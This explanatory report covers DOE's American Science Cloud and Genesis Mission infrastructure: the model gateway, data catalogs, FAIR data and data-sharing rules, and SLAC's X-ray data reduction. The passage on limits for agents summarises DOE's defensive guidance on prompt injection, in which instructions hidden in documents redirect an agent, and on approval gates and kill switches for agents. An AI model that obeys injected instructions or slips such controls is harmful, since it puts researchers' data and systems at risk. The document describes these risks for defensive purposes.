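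### The Model Access Gateway

The Model Access Gateway (MAG) is AmSC's common connection to AI models. American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* lists three things that users can reach through it:

- large language models;
- embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings;
- tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI programs to tools and data.

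The gateway has a chat page, a simple tool for building agents, and a dashboard that shows usage and allocations. AmSC plans to add more advanced agent workflows, data discovery and model evaluation. AmSC's *Frequently Asked Questions* page already presents these as part of the gateway, but the gateway's page lists them as not yet active.

A user creates a personal access token in myAmSC and gives it to a program together with the gateway's web address. The Department of Energy's *Codex CLI* (2026), a setup card for OpenAI's coding agent, shows that this takes only a few lines of configuration. The gateway accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so most existing tools need little change. It also accepts Anthropic's format for Claude models. The gateway runs on LiteLLM, open-source software that translates between the formats of different model providers.

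An example configuration in the Department of Energy's *OpenCode CLI* (2026), from July, names models from five companies:

| Company | Models in the example |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 |
| Amazon | Nova Pro 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick |

These are examples, and a project's selection may differ. In its general advice on agents, the Department of Energy tells teams to check the current list for their own token. Google and xAI are among the 24 organisations in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, but the July example includes none of their models. Those agreements are only memorandums of understanding, as FedScoop reported.

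Little is public about the commercial terms. AmSC charges use to a project's allocation, and DOE promised "No waiting on procurement" in a July video, so a team does not have to buy its own subscription. But AmSC's introduction to the gateway does not list prices or explain how long each company keeps prompts and whether it may train on them. DOE tells teams to settle those questions before they send any data, and a team that may use a model is not automatically allowed to send it every dataset in the project.

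Agents can exhaust an allocation much faster than people who use the chat page. Companies measure model use in tokens, here meaning short pieces of text and not the access tokens used for login. At each step, an agent commonly sends the model the whole history of its task again. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, then after 50 steps the history contains 100,000 tokens, but the model has received

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens.

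The cost may rise less steeply than this, because model providers often charge less for repeated text and some agents shorten the history. A long task can still cost far more than one would estimate from its final record.

The gateway has limited control over what an agent does. It returns the model's answer to a coding agent such as Codex, which runs on the researcher's computer and edits files or runs commands there. The gateway can refuse access to a model or stop answering when the allocation runs out. It cannot prevent the agent from deleting a local file, so the computer's own permissions have to block it.

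### Models on the laboratories' own machines

Childers reported that some of the models available through the gateway are open-weight models running on DOE computers rather than in a company's cloud. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the numerical values it learned in training, so that others can run and adapt it.

Argonne has the most developed inference service. According to Executive Gov, it provides general open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, models for particular sciences, and AuroraGPT, which the laboratory developed. Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) traced the design to a 2025 paper on running many AI tasks in parallel without commercial clouds. Researchers have used the service to predict disruptions in fusion plasmas and to filter data from particle colliders.

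Users from Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Berkeley and Livermore can sign in to Argonne's service with their home credentials, which is already close to the single login that AmSC wants for computing jobs. ALCF's *User guide* shows that programmers can adapt a program written for OpenAI's Python library to use the service by changing the web address and adding a Globus token.

Running a model on a supercomputer makes most sense for very large batches, such as classifying millions of papers or simulation records. Starting up thousands of nodes to answer a single question would be wasteful. ModCon (2026) reported that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters processed 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes on 2,048 of Aurora's nodes, about a fifth of the machine. That is roughly 670,000 tokens per second, or 1.2 million per node-hour.

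In January, AmSC had early versions of inference services at Argonne, Oak Ridge and NERSC. It planned to make them available as one service, but its product page, *AmSC Inference Engine*, is still a placeholder with the status "TBD".

DOE also announced on 7 August 2026 that it would develop its own open-weight models, starting with Genesis-Science-1, which it is building with the AI company Arcee, according to *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026). Outside groups had until 14 August to offer contributions to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and until 25 August for fine-tuning. DOE planned to open further rounds about every three months.

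A laboratory that holds a model's weights can keep using the same version for years, which helps other scientists reproduce its results. It can also keep sensitive prompts on its own machines. The model still has to be good enough for researchers to choose it over the commercial ones on the gateway. The first deadline was one week after the announcement, which left outsiders little time to prepare substantial contributions.

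### The model catalog and experiment tracking

AmSC uses a model catalog and MLflow, an open-source program that records experiments, to help teams find each other's fine-tuned models and learn how they were trained. During training, a script sends MLflow each run's settings, accuracy and output files. In the Berkeley example, the scientist could compare ten training runs and see which settings produced the best model.

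AmSC runs MLflow, which tracks experiments, on Amazon's cloud. By January the team had tested connections from Argonne, Brookhaven, NERSC and Oak Ridge. AmSC's *Product Catalog* now groups experiment tracking with model registration and fine-tuning, and lists standard sets of AI software that should work across the facilities. MLflow can also record an agent's work. The Prometheus team, which develops AI for nuclear power plants, set up its agents to send a trace of their steps automatically.

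Software could extract the information for a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, abilities and limits, but in May it could not yet send the card to the AmSC catalog. ModCon kept a separate collection of more than 350 model and agent cards. It is also developing an "AI Discovery Engine". A scientist would describe a problem in ordinary language, and the engine would propose a workflow built from models and agents in that collection.

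### What ModCon adds

Rick Stevens of Argonne directs ModCon. Sixteen early model teams, working on subjects from power grids to particle accelerators, tested the platform and told its developers what they needed.

Its agent group, led by Ian Foster of Argonne, is working on ways to coordinate thousands of models, agents and tool calls at once. DOE directs teams to several existing frameworks, each suited to a different job:

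- URSA plans a scientific task and carries it out step by step;
- MADA provides specialist agents for setting up and analysing simulations;
- Academy keeps agents running for long periods across several computers;
- ExaServe runs a team's own copy of a model on a supercomputer and is not itself an agent framework.

The Department of Energy advises teams to start with an ordinary script or a single model call if that is enough. This makes sense for a calculation that runs the same way every time, because an agent would add cost and new ways to fail without making any useful decisions.

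ModCon's evaluation group is building a common test system. A team supplies a benchmark (a set of tasks with data and a way to score the answers), and the system runs a model or agent on it. The system produces scores and an analysis of unusual errors, which experts can review before the results go on a public leaderboard. Early benchmarks include SciCode, which tests scientific programming, and tasks from ModCon's own accelerator and X-ray imaging teams. Such tests can reveal that a model with a good average score produces output that violates a physical law in rare cases.

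Scientific models can also become outdated as instruments change. A ModCon framework called APEIRON checks for drift, a growing mismatch between a model's predictions and new measurements, and starts further training when it finds it. ModCon had built the framework by April 2026 but was still working on using it at large scale.

The safety group has designed a set of agents to inspect other teams' models. The first agent compiles a file on a model from its code, weights, purpose and sample outputs. Others estimate how uncertain the model's answers are, look for ways to attack it, suggest defences and try to explain its behaviour. Teams can run these checks on a laptop, in a test environment or automatically whenever someone changes the code. They receive a report with suggested actions, and the model's developers decide what to fix. Because language models do much of the inspection, it may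 miss flaws or report false ones.

### Limits on agents, user vetting and logs

DOE's most detailed public rules for agents are in the Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, guidance for Genesis teams. It starts from the principle that an instruction in a prompt is not a security control. A model told never to delete files may do so anyway, so the operating system, job scheduler or API must block the action. A person should approve an agent's request before it:

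- deletes data or changes shared records;
- installs software or changes the computing environment;
- submits a large or expensive job;
- sends email, publishes anything or contacts an outside service;
- changes permissions or controls equipment.

Under these rules, the software that the agent installed for MATEY would have needed approval. The SLAC-led team would also have needed approval to connect to Discord, the commercial chat service it used to manage its Perlmutter jobs.

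In the guidance, DOE pays particular attention to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent reads. The danger is greatest when the same agent can read private data, take in untrusted material and send information out. DOE tells teams to remove one of those abilities or put an enforced control or a person between them. Teams should also limit time, cost and the number of jobs, and be able to stop an agent without its cooperation, for example by cancelling its token.

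These are instructions to research teams and do not describe what AmSC enforces. AmSC and its sites have documented more basic controls: accounts, project membership, tokens, allocations and queue rules. Argonne's API, for instance, checks the token and has no separate setting for an agent. An agent that uses a scientist's token can generally do whatever the scientist could do with it, and the centre may be unable to tell from the login which of them submitted a job. DOE recommends giving each agent a separate identity with narrower permissions where possible, but AmSC's guide to accounts and projects describes roles only for people.

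AmSC has published little about how it vets users. Someone reviews each applicant's form and a project leader must approve their membership, but the getting-started guide does not explain what the reviewers check or why they might refuse an account. Participating laboratories and computing centres can also apply their own checks.

DOE asks teams to log the model and its version, the instructions, tool calls, approvals, errors and costs, but to keep passwords and sensitive data out of the logs. It also asks them to name someone to read the logs and respond to alerts. The gateway's dashboard shows requests and usage, but AmSC's public guides do not specify how much of each prompt the gateway stores, for how long, or who can read it.

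## How datasets are described, found, moved and shared

Once researchers have an account and a project, they have to find a suitable dataset, get permission to use it and copy it to a computer that can train a model on it. AmSC had prototypes of a data catalog and a transfer service by January 2026. In summer 2026 both were still open only to early users, and the rules on who may use which data were less complete than the software.

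An invented dataset makes the process easier to follow. Suppose a DOE laboratory tests a new particle detector for three weeks. The detector has 1,024 channels, each connected to one sensor, and it records 40 million events, meaning the passage of 40 million particles. Each reading takes two bytes, so the files come to about 82 gigabytes. The laboratory hopes that others will use them to train a model to tell electrons from pions, another kind of subatomic particle. The work would go roughly like this:

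1. The laboratory cleans and checks the files and converts them to a common format.
2. Its staff describe the dataset and give it a permanent identifier.
3. They register the description in the AmSC Data Catalog, with a link to the files.
4. They set rules on who may see and use the data.
5. A researcher or AI agent finds the entry, reads the description and gets permission.
6. A transfer service copies the files to a computing centre.
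7. The researcher trains the model there and records which dataset it learned from.

### FAIR data and AI-ready data

DOE wants its data to be FAIR, which stands for four properties:

- **Findable:** the data have a permanent identifier and a description that search software can read.
- **Accessible:** there is a clear way to get the data, including any permission needed.
- **Interoperable:** common formats, units and terms allow other programs to combine them with other data.
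- **Reusable:** their origin, quality and licence are clear enough for someone else to use them.

Data can be FAIR without being public. DOE's *Contribute to a FAIR, Machine-Actionable Web of Science*, a guide for Genesis research teams, applies the FAIR principles to raw files and internal data as well as published results. The department still has much to do on its public data too. Its *Open Data Plan* (2025) counted more than 3,700 DOE data assets on Data.gov, the federal government's public catalog, and aimed to make them more FAIR.

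AI-ready data must also be clean, validated and described well enough to train a model. The American Science Cloud team explained that this does not require a single format, because each field of science needs its own standards. Diana McSpadden, a data steward at Jefferson Lab, went further in a talk on preserving data from a particle collider, saying there is "no universal AI-ready standard, only AI-ready for X" (McSpadden, 2026, *ModCon Metadata and Datacards*). For instance, a model that sorts particles needs examples with correct labels, while a model that imitates a simulation needs the simulation's inputs matched to its outputs. McSpadden also warned that FAIR data are "not always ready to train".

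A model could learn the wrong thing from the detector dataset even if the dataset were perfectly FAIR. Suppose the accelerator supplied 30 million pions in the first two weeks and 10 million electrons in the third, and an engineer raised the gain of the detector's amplifiers by 8% between the two runs. Every later reading, including the faint background noise, would be 8% larger. If most of the 1,024 channels record only noise in any one event, a program can estimate the noise level to within about 2%. That is precise enough to sort around 96% of the events correctly without learning anything about electrons or pions. This method would not work on new data recorded at the same gain for both particles.

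Researchers commonly set aside a random tenth of the events to check a model, but this test would not reveal the fault because the electrons in that tenth would also have the higher gain. Someone who knew about the change could divide the third week's readings by 1.08. Other differences between the weeks, such as temperature, might remain, so the safest remedy would be to record both particles again with the same settings.

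### Three levels of description

The Genesis data team has set three levels of dataset description. Dana Grisham of Sandia National Laboratories, who co-leads the team, outlined them in *DOE Data Days 2026* (Grisham, 2026). The table applies the levels to the invented dataset.

| Level | Purpose | Detector dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog metadata | Short, standard fields that let software find and manage the data | Title, identifier, owner, size, format, location, access level |
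| Data card | An explanation of the dataset for people and AI programs | 40 million events in 1,024 channels; faulty channels; gain change after week two; permitted uses |
| Data sheet | A full account of how and why people made the dataset, and its limits | Why each particle had its own week; how operators recognised bad runs; why the data are unsuitable for a particle classifier |

The Department of Energy says every Genesis dataset should have a data card, whatever its size or sensitivity and whether or not it has been published. Data sheets take much more work, and the data team intends them for outstanding published datasets. Software can help with a first draft of a data sheet, but Grisham wants people to write them because they should capture "tacit information", which is what an experiment's staff know but have never written down.

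A data card combines structured fields with ordinary text. McSpadden grouped the fields by purpose. Four groups correspond to the FAIR principles, a fifth covers matters such as privacy and export control, and the last covers use by AI. There, the dataset's owners must specify whether others may use the data to train, run or evaluate a model. They also note biases and safety concerns.

The card can also link a dataset to the raw data, the calibration, the software that produced it and any models trained on it. McSpadden's sample card does this for monitors in the particle beam at Oak Ridge's neutron source. If the detector laboratory found an error in its calibration a year later, it could use these links to trace which models had been trained on the faulty data.

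Each dataset needs an identifier that stays the same when its files move. Published datasets can get a digital object identifier (DOI), the kind that journals use for articles. For datasets that have not yet been published, Oak Ridge's computing centre is developing a service called Atlas, which will issue another type of identifier, the Archival Resource Key. Atlas is not yet available to the Genesis research teams, according to DOE.

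The finished data card template came out on 1 July 2026. In June, McSpadden described the current phase as writing cards for existing datasets and testing whether they help anyone. Later, teams would write the card as they collect the data. DOE provides instructions for a coding agent to fill in the template by examining a dataset and its documents. The agent could count events and channels in the detector files, but it would probably miss the gain change unless someone had written it down.

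E3SM, DOE's Earth system modelling project, explains what the folders contain in a README file for data shared with the Genesis Mission. One folder contains starting conditions for a model to correct, and another contains old predictions, which researchers can use to work out how far the simulation drifts. Without this short explanation, a newcomer might mistake the old predictions for measurements.

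### The catalog and the lakehouse

The laboratories and facilities already have their own catalogs. American Science Cloud's *Data Catalog* describes the new service as "a catalog of catalogs" that brings their entries together. The service runs on OpenMetadata, an open-source program. For most datasets, it stores only the description, the location and the method of access, and the files stay where they are.

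A laboratory's software can add or update catalog entries through the API, or a connector can copy changes from the laboratory's own catalog. Data owners at the infrastructure partners remain responsible for their entries. If a laboratory moves its files and nobody updates the link, the dataset will still appear in searches but the transfer will fail.

The catalog requires only a minimal set of fields, which makes it easier for laboratories to take part. But a researcher cannot search for "both particles at the same gain" if the gain appears only in a notebook at the laboratory. AmSC could find the weakest descriptions with OpenMetadata's tools, which measure how many entries have an owner and how complete their documentation is.

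People can search the catalog through a web page, and programs can search it through AmSC's Python library. According to American Science Cloud's *AmSC Python SDK*, the library can also transfer data, but its catalog interface is a draft. AI agents can search the catalog too. In a January demonstration by the American Science Cloud team, a user asked an agent which datasets were relevant to critical minerals, and the agent looked for them in the catalog.

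Users who find an entry in the catalog still need permission to access the files. The catalog is meant to control access by project and by sensitivity label, and each site also has its own permissions. The American Science Cloud scheduled support for data cards and other Genesis cards for 15 September 2026, and for sensitivity labels for 1 October.

Agents also need to understand the rules of the repositories that hold the data. Many repositories publish their terms only as ordinary text, so a program cannot reliably tell whether it may download 10,000 files and train on them. Kuchar (2026), in *From Repositories to Infrastructure*, presented a DOE working group's solution, a standard description of the repository itself. It has three levels:

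- a minimum record of who runs the repository and what type it is;
- details of its APIs, formats, licences and rules on automated copying;
- machine-readable rules on access and AI use, with information on the meaning and origin of the data.

Here "AI-ready" also means that software can check what it is allowed to do with the data. Adoption is voluntary, and the group planned to try the scheme at a few repositories in 2026.

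AmSC does store some data itself, in a "lakehouse". A lakehouse combines a data lake, a large store of files in many formats, with a data warehouse, which holds tables that users can search. American Science Cloud's *Data Lakehouse* describes a store on Amazon's cloud for curated, AI-ready tables. The data are in Parquet files, which keep the values of each column together. Apache Iceberg, which AWS (2025) defines as an open-source table format, tracks which files make up each version of a table.

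Suppose the detector laboratory makes a summary table with one row for each of the 40 million events and 200 columns of four-byte numbers. The table takes 32 gigabytes before compression. A researcher who wants to compare the noise level from week to week needs only two columns, or 320 megabytes, but with an ordinary row-by-row file, the computer would usually have to read all 32 gigabytes.

The lakehouse suits tables better than images or other complex data, and AmSC's support for those is still undecided. Someone must also curate the data first. DOE's Joint Genome Institute began a pilot lakehouse in October 2024 with three other biological and environmental data sources. Berkeley Lab's *AI is data hungry* (2025) described organising their data as "time-consuming".

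### Data contracts and the planned Discovery Engine

The wider Genesis platform will leave curation, storage and access control to the group responsible for each body of data. Grisham said "data contracts" would set the requirements for taking part. In the software industry, a data contract is an agreement between the suppliers and users of data. For the detector, it might specify the names and units of the columns, the required descriptions, and how much notice the laboratory must give before changing the format. An agent could then rely on the "energy" column keeping the same unit from one month to the next.

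A data contract of this kind keeps programs working. A dataset can also need a data use agreement, a separate legal document that governs who may use the data and for what purpose.

DOE hopes that standard descriptions will allow more than keyword search. ModCon's planned Discovery Engine would then propose workflows that include data and computers as well as models and agents, each of which is supposed to have a card. If a physicist asked for a way to separate electrons from pions, the engine could propose the detector data, a model to fine-tune and a computer to run it on. It should reject the data if their card clearly warns about the gain, but it could recommend them without a caveat if the card is incomplete.

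DOE's *Models Team Fact Sheet* already uses the name "discovery engine" for less ambitious software, the searchable repository of cards. Grisham's team also wants the platform to be able to store its agents' reasoning steps, the corrections people make and the final results, so that later models can learn from them. These records would also need owners and access rules, because an agent that has worked with private data may repeat parts of that data in its notes.

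### Copying data with Globus

The main transfer tool is Globus. A researcher signs in, chooses the source and destination "collections" (folders or file systems that Globus can reach), selects the files and starts the copy. The files travel between the two sites without passing through the researcher's laptop. At 10 gigabits per second, the 82 gigabytes of detector data would take a little over a minute.

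If the destination already has an older copy, Globus can transfer only what has changed. DOE's *Globus Tools* (2026) lists four ways to compare the files: by whether they exist, by size, by modification time or by checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The choice matters if, for example, the laboratory corrects the gain and saves the new readings in the same format, because each file will stay the same size. Comparing by size would then leave the faulty data in place, while comparing by checksum would replace it.

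Researchers can also share a folder without copying it, if the site's administrators allow sharing from that storage system. They create a "guest collection" and name the people or groups who may open it. A related service, Globus Compute, sends a small program to the data, so a user could, for example, count the electrons in each run at the detector laboratory and bring back only the totals.

AmSC has its own transfer service, based on Globus. American Science Cloud's *Data Movement* lists single sign-on and other transfer methods, including one from Fermilab, as goals for the service by 31 August 2026. The service is also meant to stream data directly from an experiment to a computer while the experiment is running. Some users have already switched to it. McReynolds told Lee that his team's automated processes at six X-ray and neutron facilities had previously relied on an outside company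 to move files.

### The High Performance Data Facility

DOE's computing centres exist mainly to run calculations, and they often limit how long users may keep files. The High Performance Data Facility (HPDF) is supposed to specialise in storing, managing and analysing data. DOE awarded the project in October 2023, two years before AmSC began.

HPDF's design has a central hub and "spokes", which are sites elsewhere that add storage, computing or support for particular scientists. HPDF's *High Performance Data Facility* (2024) says the hub will use "active-active failover" across different locations, meaning that more than one system runs at a time and another can take over if one fails. A data service needs this more than an ordinary supercomputer does, because an experiment that streams its measurements to a distant site may lose them if that site fails, whereas a training job can wait for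 repairs.

Officials broke ground in June 2026 on a building for HPDF at Jefferson Lab's campus in Newport News, Virginia. The building will be 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres), with funding of roughly $43 million from the state and $6 million in seed money, according to Virginia Business. About a third of the space will be a hall for computing equipment, according to the Virginia Tech Corporate Research Center (VTCRC, 2026). The state's money pays for a basic shell with walls, a roof, lighting and minimal heating. DOE's *High Performance Data Facility (HPDF) Project* gives a cost of $300 million to $500 million for HPDF itself, an early range from the stage at which DOE approves the need for a project.

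HPDF therefore cannot yet take over storing the laboratories' data. Monga told ESnet that, for now, the project is helping to ensure that data from different experiments can be used together.

### Who decides on release

AmSC can show that a dataset exists and move it to another site, but the institutions and programmes responsible for the dataset generally decide whether to release it. DOE's *Prepare for Data Preservation and Sharing* tells Genesis teams to have data reviewed before sharing them outside the project. The review may cover inventions, copyright, export controls and security, and each institution has its own procedure and timetable.

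DOE's *Data Management* requires a plan that covers the data from creation until after the project ends. When the project ends, DOE expects teams to publish data in suitable repositories and to keep unpublished material in a repository with access controls. DOE provides a map of repositories but does not require teams to choose from it.

The department encourages teams to share as much as they can, but its general standard is "appropriate" sharing, which aims for the greatest public access consistent with other interests, including privacy, confidential business information, intellectual property, security, US competitiveness and the cost of keeping the data. This standard leaves much to judgement. The detector laboratory could defend either publishing its readings for the sake of science or withholding them because a foreign manufacturer could use them to improve a competing product. DOE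 is still developing the mission's own procedure for such decisions.

Visiting scientists may spend years preparing an experiment and want to publish before competitors can use the data, so facilities often keep new data private to the visiting team for a time. DOE's Genesis guidance sets no common length for these embargoes. McSpadden argued that each research community needs to agree on when to share data and which files count as the data "underlying a publication".

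During an embargo, a laboratory could keep the files private but register the dataset so that others would know whom to ask. AI makes an embargo harder to enforce. If the visiting team trained a model on the data and released the model after six months, others would benefit from the data before the embargo ended, and might recover some of it from the model. An embargo therefore needs to cover models trained on the data as well as the files. The data card can list prohibited uses, but someone must enter them and the systems must enforce them.

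Companies that pay the full cost of proprietary research at a DOE user facility can generally keep the results private. The American Science Cloud team planned separate secure areas for such data, where the provider would control who could access it and where it could move.

### What companies can use

A company can usually download and train on any dataset DOE has released to the public, subject to the licence. It needs an agreement to use other unclassified data. PYMNTS reported that the executive order directed DOE to open the platform to universities and businesses through cooperative research agreements and standard contracts for using data and sharing models, and to tightly control access for partners outside the government.

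A ModCon team matches companies with laboratories and tries to simplify agreements while protecting data and intellectual property, according to DOE's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026). DOE has also said the team would write standard language for "lightweight agreements".

A contract for using laboratory data to train AI needs to cover the resulting model as well as access to the files. Suppose a company uses unpublished detector data to improve a commercial model. The laboratory could require the company to delete its copy of the data after a year, but this would not undo the data's effect on the model. The parties would need to agree beforehand whether the company may sell the model, whether the laboratory may use it, and what happens if some of the data later prove to be confidential.

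According to the American Science Cloud website, secure access to data in commercial clouds will create "new avenues for industry and the public". The website does not list the datasets or the terms of access. These details have become more important as companies have contributed more to the mission. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Several of these companies develop models that could benefit from the laboratories' data. Whether a company may train on what researchers upload depends on the agreement for each service, because contributing credits does not by itself give the company that right.

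Publishers worry instead that AI developers will use their articles without permission. STM (2026), a trade association for academic publishers, asked DOE for strong protection of intellectual property and openness about what models are trained on. DOE's model cards are supposed to describe the training data, which partly meets the second request, but they do not settle when a developer needs a publisher's permission.

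### Problems the data team has yet to solve

Grisham listed the data team's "major challenges", starting with data use agreements, which were a problem inside DOE as well as with universities and companies. Different contractors run the laboratories, weapons plants and user facilities under different rules, so a researcher at one site may need a formal agreement to use data from another.

For security, the team also has to decide whether an agent should have the same access as the person who started it. A scientist allowed to read 1,000 datasets will probably open a few, while an agent could read them all in an afternoon. It could also combine harmless facts into something sensitive, a risk that matters most for weapons data. In its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Data Team*, DOE promises detailed access controls and records that people can audit, but the team was still "standing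 up" both.

The list also included modernising large stores of old data. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports fusion power, raised the same problem in *The Genesis Mission aims to accelerate fusion energy* (2026), which urged DOE to prioritise validating and curating experimental fusion data. DOE's answer is to automate as much of the preparation as possible, with people guiding the software. That should work well for converting formats and finding missing values, but it will help less with a 30-year-old experiment if nobody remembers how the instruments behaved.

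The last problem Grisham named was the data skills of staff and organisations. McSpadden complained of "enormous pressure" on researchers to supply metadata and context, and wanted them to have to write each idea only once. DOE offers an agent that fills in data cards and lets teams complete the cards gradually. Kuchar said that most of the work for repositories would be matching existing descriptions to the new standard. These measures save typing, but a scientist still has to check the result, which takes time from research. Some critics also fear that Genesis is taking money from other research, though Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting funds to it, according to Zhang.

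## SLAC's data: the X-ray laser and the Rubin Observatory

SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, which Stanford University runs for DOE in Menlo Park, California, handles data from two instruments that produce very large amounts of it. The Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS) is an X-ray laser that takes snapshots of atoms and molecules in motion. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photographs the southern sky with a camera that SLAC built. According to Stanford University's *How SLAC is powering America's AI science transformation*, an article that SLAC first published in June 2026, LCLS will generate up to 40 terabytes a second and Rubin will generate 30 petabytes in ten years. The LCLS figure is a theoretical maximum, far more than its detectors produce or its disks store. The Rubin figure is half of what SLAC gave a year earlier.

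### How LCLS makes data

LCLS accelerates bunches of electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets, which make them swerve from side to side and emit X-rays. Each X-ray pulse lasts at most about 500 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds), short enough to capture a molecule in the middle of a reaction. In many experiments, the pulse records the sample's structure before destroying it, and the next pulse hits a fresh sample.

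No two pulses are identical, so scientists need to know which readings belong to which pulse. *Massive Scale Data Analytics at LCLS-II* (Thayer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the data system matches them. The system gives every pulse a timestamp and a unique number, and each detector attaches the timestamp to its reading. Software then gathers all the readings from one pulse into an "event", which might include an X-ray image, the position of the beam and the temperature of the sample.

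The original accelerator delivers 120 pulses a second. Its superconducting successor, LCLS-II, should eventually deliver up to a million. *A new world record* (Sundermier, 2025) reported that LCLS-II was running at up to 33,000 pulses a second for users and had reached 93,000 in a demonstration. At 33,000 pulses a second, a measurement that needs 100 million pulses takes 51 minutes, compared with nearly ten days at 120.

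According to *LCLS-II Status and Plans* (Zimmer, 2026), SLAC shut down the superconducting accelerator at the end of 2025 for an upgrade that will raise its beam energy, and expects to restart it in early 2027. The accelerator behind the 40-terabyte figure was therefore off when SLAC published its article, and had not yet reached a million pulses a second.

### The zettabyte figure

SLAC's article also puts the yearly total in zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, or 1,000 exabytes, and an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes. The calculation for a full year is:

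40 terabytes per second × 31,536,000 seconds = 1.26 billion terabytes, or about 1.3 zettabytes.

For this to happen, LCLS would have to run all year at a million pulses a second, with its detectors sending 40 megabytes per pulse, roughly a 20-megapixel image at two bytes per pixel. No LCLS camera can take full images that fast. SLAC's new ePixUHR camera takes 35,000 a second, and the laboratory plans cameras that would take up to 100,000.

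*Lossy Compression of Scientific Data* (Cappello, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists four cameras as the largest planned for the next few years. One has 16 megapixels and would produce about 1 terabyte a second, and the other three have 4 megapixels each and similar image rates. All four together would produce less than 2 terabytes a second.

| Data | Rate | Total for a year without a break |
|---|---|---|
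| SLAC's ceiling | 40 terabytes a second | 1,260 exabytes |
| One planned 16-megapixel camera, before reduction | About 1 terabyte a second | 32 exabytes |
| LCLS-II in 2023, before reduction | 200 gigabytes a second | 6.3 exabytes |
| LCLS-II in 2023, after reduction | 20 gigabytes a second | 0.63 exabytes |
| LCLS at 120 pulses a second | 1–5 gigabytes a second | 0.03–0.16 exabytes |

Thayer and colleagues reported the 2023 rates and expected them to reach more than 1,000 gigabytes a second before reduction and 100 after it from 2029. In slides, Thayer (2023) reported that the data system was already acquiring 200 gigabytes a second at a readout rate of 1 million events a second. The accelerator has yet to match that readout rate.

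A typical experiment also lasts three to five 12-hour shifts, not a year. At 20 gigabytes a second, a shift produces 864 terabytes, close to the team's estimate of 1 petabyte. LCLS hosts about 100 experiments a year. If each one kept 5 petabytes, a high estimate, the total would be half an exabyte a year, or about 1/2,500 of the ceiling.

### Why LCLS cannot store everything

A camera producing 1 terabyte a second would generate 43 petabytes in a single shift. The largest disk system at SLAC's computing facility had about 13 petabytes free in 2025, according to slides from SLAC, so the camera would fill it in less than four hours. Scientists cannot wait for the disks to catch up, because they have only a few days at the instrument and may not get another chance.

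Analysis is a bottleneck too. In SLAC's *Productive, Performant Software for Large Scale Scientific Data Analysis* (2025), a collection of workshop abstracts, Joshua Turner described a technique for studying fluctuations in materials. Five minutes of data from this technique take 25 minutes to analyse. He estimated that five minutes of data collected at the highest pulse rate would take a couple of thousand hours.

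### How the reduction works

A layer of processors called the Data Reduction Pipeline sits between the detectors and the disks. It is designed to shrink the data about tenfold on average, but the method depends on the experiment. In serial crystallography, for example, scientists send a stream of tiny protein crystals through the beam, and each crystal that a pulse hits scatters X-rays into a pattern of bright points called Bragg spots. The scientists combine many thousands of these patterns to work out where the protein's atoms are.

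The first step is to veto, or discard, events with little information. Many pulses miss the crystals, so software counts the Bragg spots in each image and rejects images with too few. This usually removes between 20% and 80% of the data, and about half on average, according to *A Survey on Error-Bounded Lossy Compression for Scientific Datasets* (2024). When a crystallography station at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in France opened in 2022, staff recorded the spot counts but left the veto off. They now use it in most experiments and can adjust the threshold while an experiment runs, according to *Application of signal separation to diffraction image compression and serial crystallography* (2024).

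The pipeline can then extract features, keeping measurements calculated from the data instead of the data themselves. In one LCLS instrument, X-rays knock electrons out of molecules, and detectors record an electrical signal as the electrons arrive. The software first keeps only the parts of the signal above a threshold, then reduces each peak to an arrival time and a detector number. For an image, it might keep only the region around the spots or the average brightness at each angle.

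LCLS compresses the remaining data. Lossless compression, which allows an exact reconstruction, only halves the size of typical X-ray data because random noise has no pattern to exploit. LCLS therefore also uses lossy compression, which changes the values slightly. One method, ROIBIN-SZ, preserves small rectangles around the Bragg spots exactly. In the rest of the image, it merges each block of four pixels into one and compresses the result within a set error limit.

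If the veto removes a fraction *v* of the events and compression shrinks the rest by a factor *c*, the total reduction is

*R* = *c* ÷ (1 − *v*).

If LCLS vetoes half the events and lossless compression halves the remaining data, *R* is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. To reach a factor of ten, LCLS would have to veto 80% of the events at the same compression, or still veto half and compress the rest fivefold. Cappello and colleagues reported that, in tests on older data recorded at 120 pulses a second, lossy compression achieved a factor of 90 for crystallography and 9 for another kind of X-ray scattering without harming the scientific results.

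Compressing the data fast enough is harder. LCLS staff calculated that compressing the scattering data without GPUs would take nearly 1,000 computers with 64 processor cores each, too many for their small team to maintain. They hope that one GPU can handle 50 gigabytes a second, so that 20 would be enough for the largest camera. Ryan Herbst, SLAC's chief engineer, has described a system in which a single GPU takes in 50 gigabytes a second from a camera that records 35,000 images a second, and outputs 5 gigabytes a second. In *Firmware Architecture for the ePixUHR Detector Enabling 35-kHz X-ray Imaging*, Ruckman, Alnajjar and colleagues (2026) reported that they could reliably record 35,000 images a second and deliver the data to the GPU, but in May 2026 they were still completing the GPU's part of the work.

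Some detectors will discard data even earlier. For rates above 100,000 images a second, SLAC is developing chips called SparkPix that can send only the pixels brighter than a set threshold, according to *Discrete Wavelet Transform for Serial X-ray Crystallography Image Segmentation* (2026).

### What reduction costs later AI models

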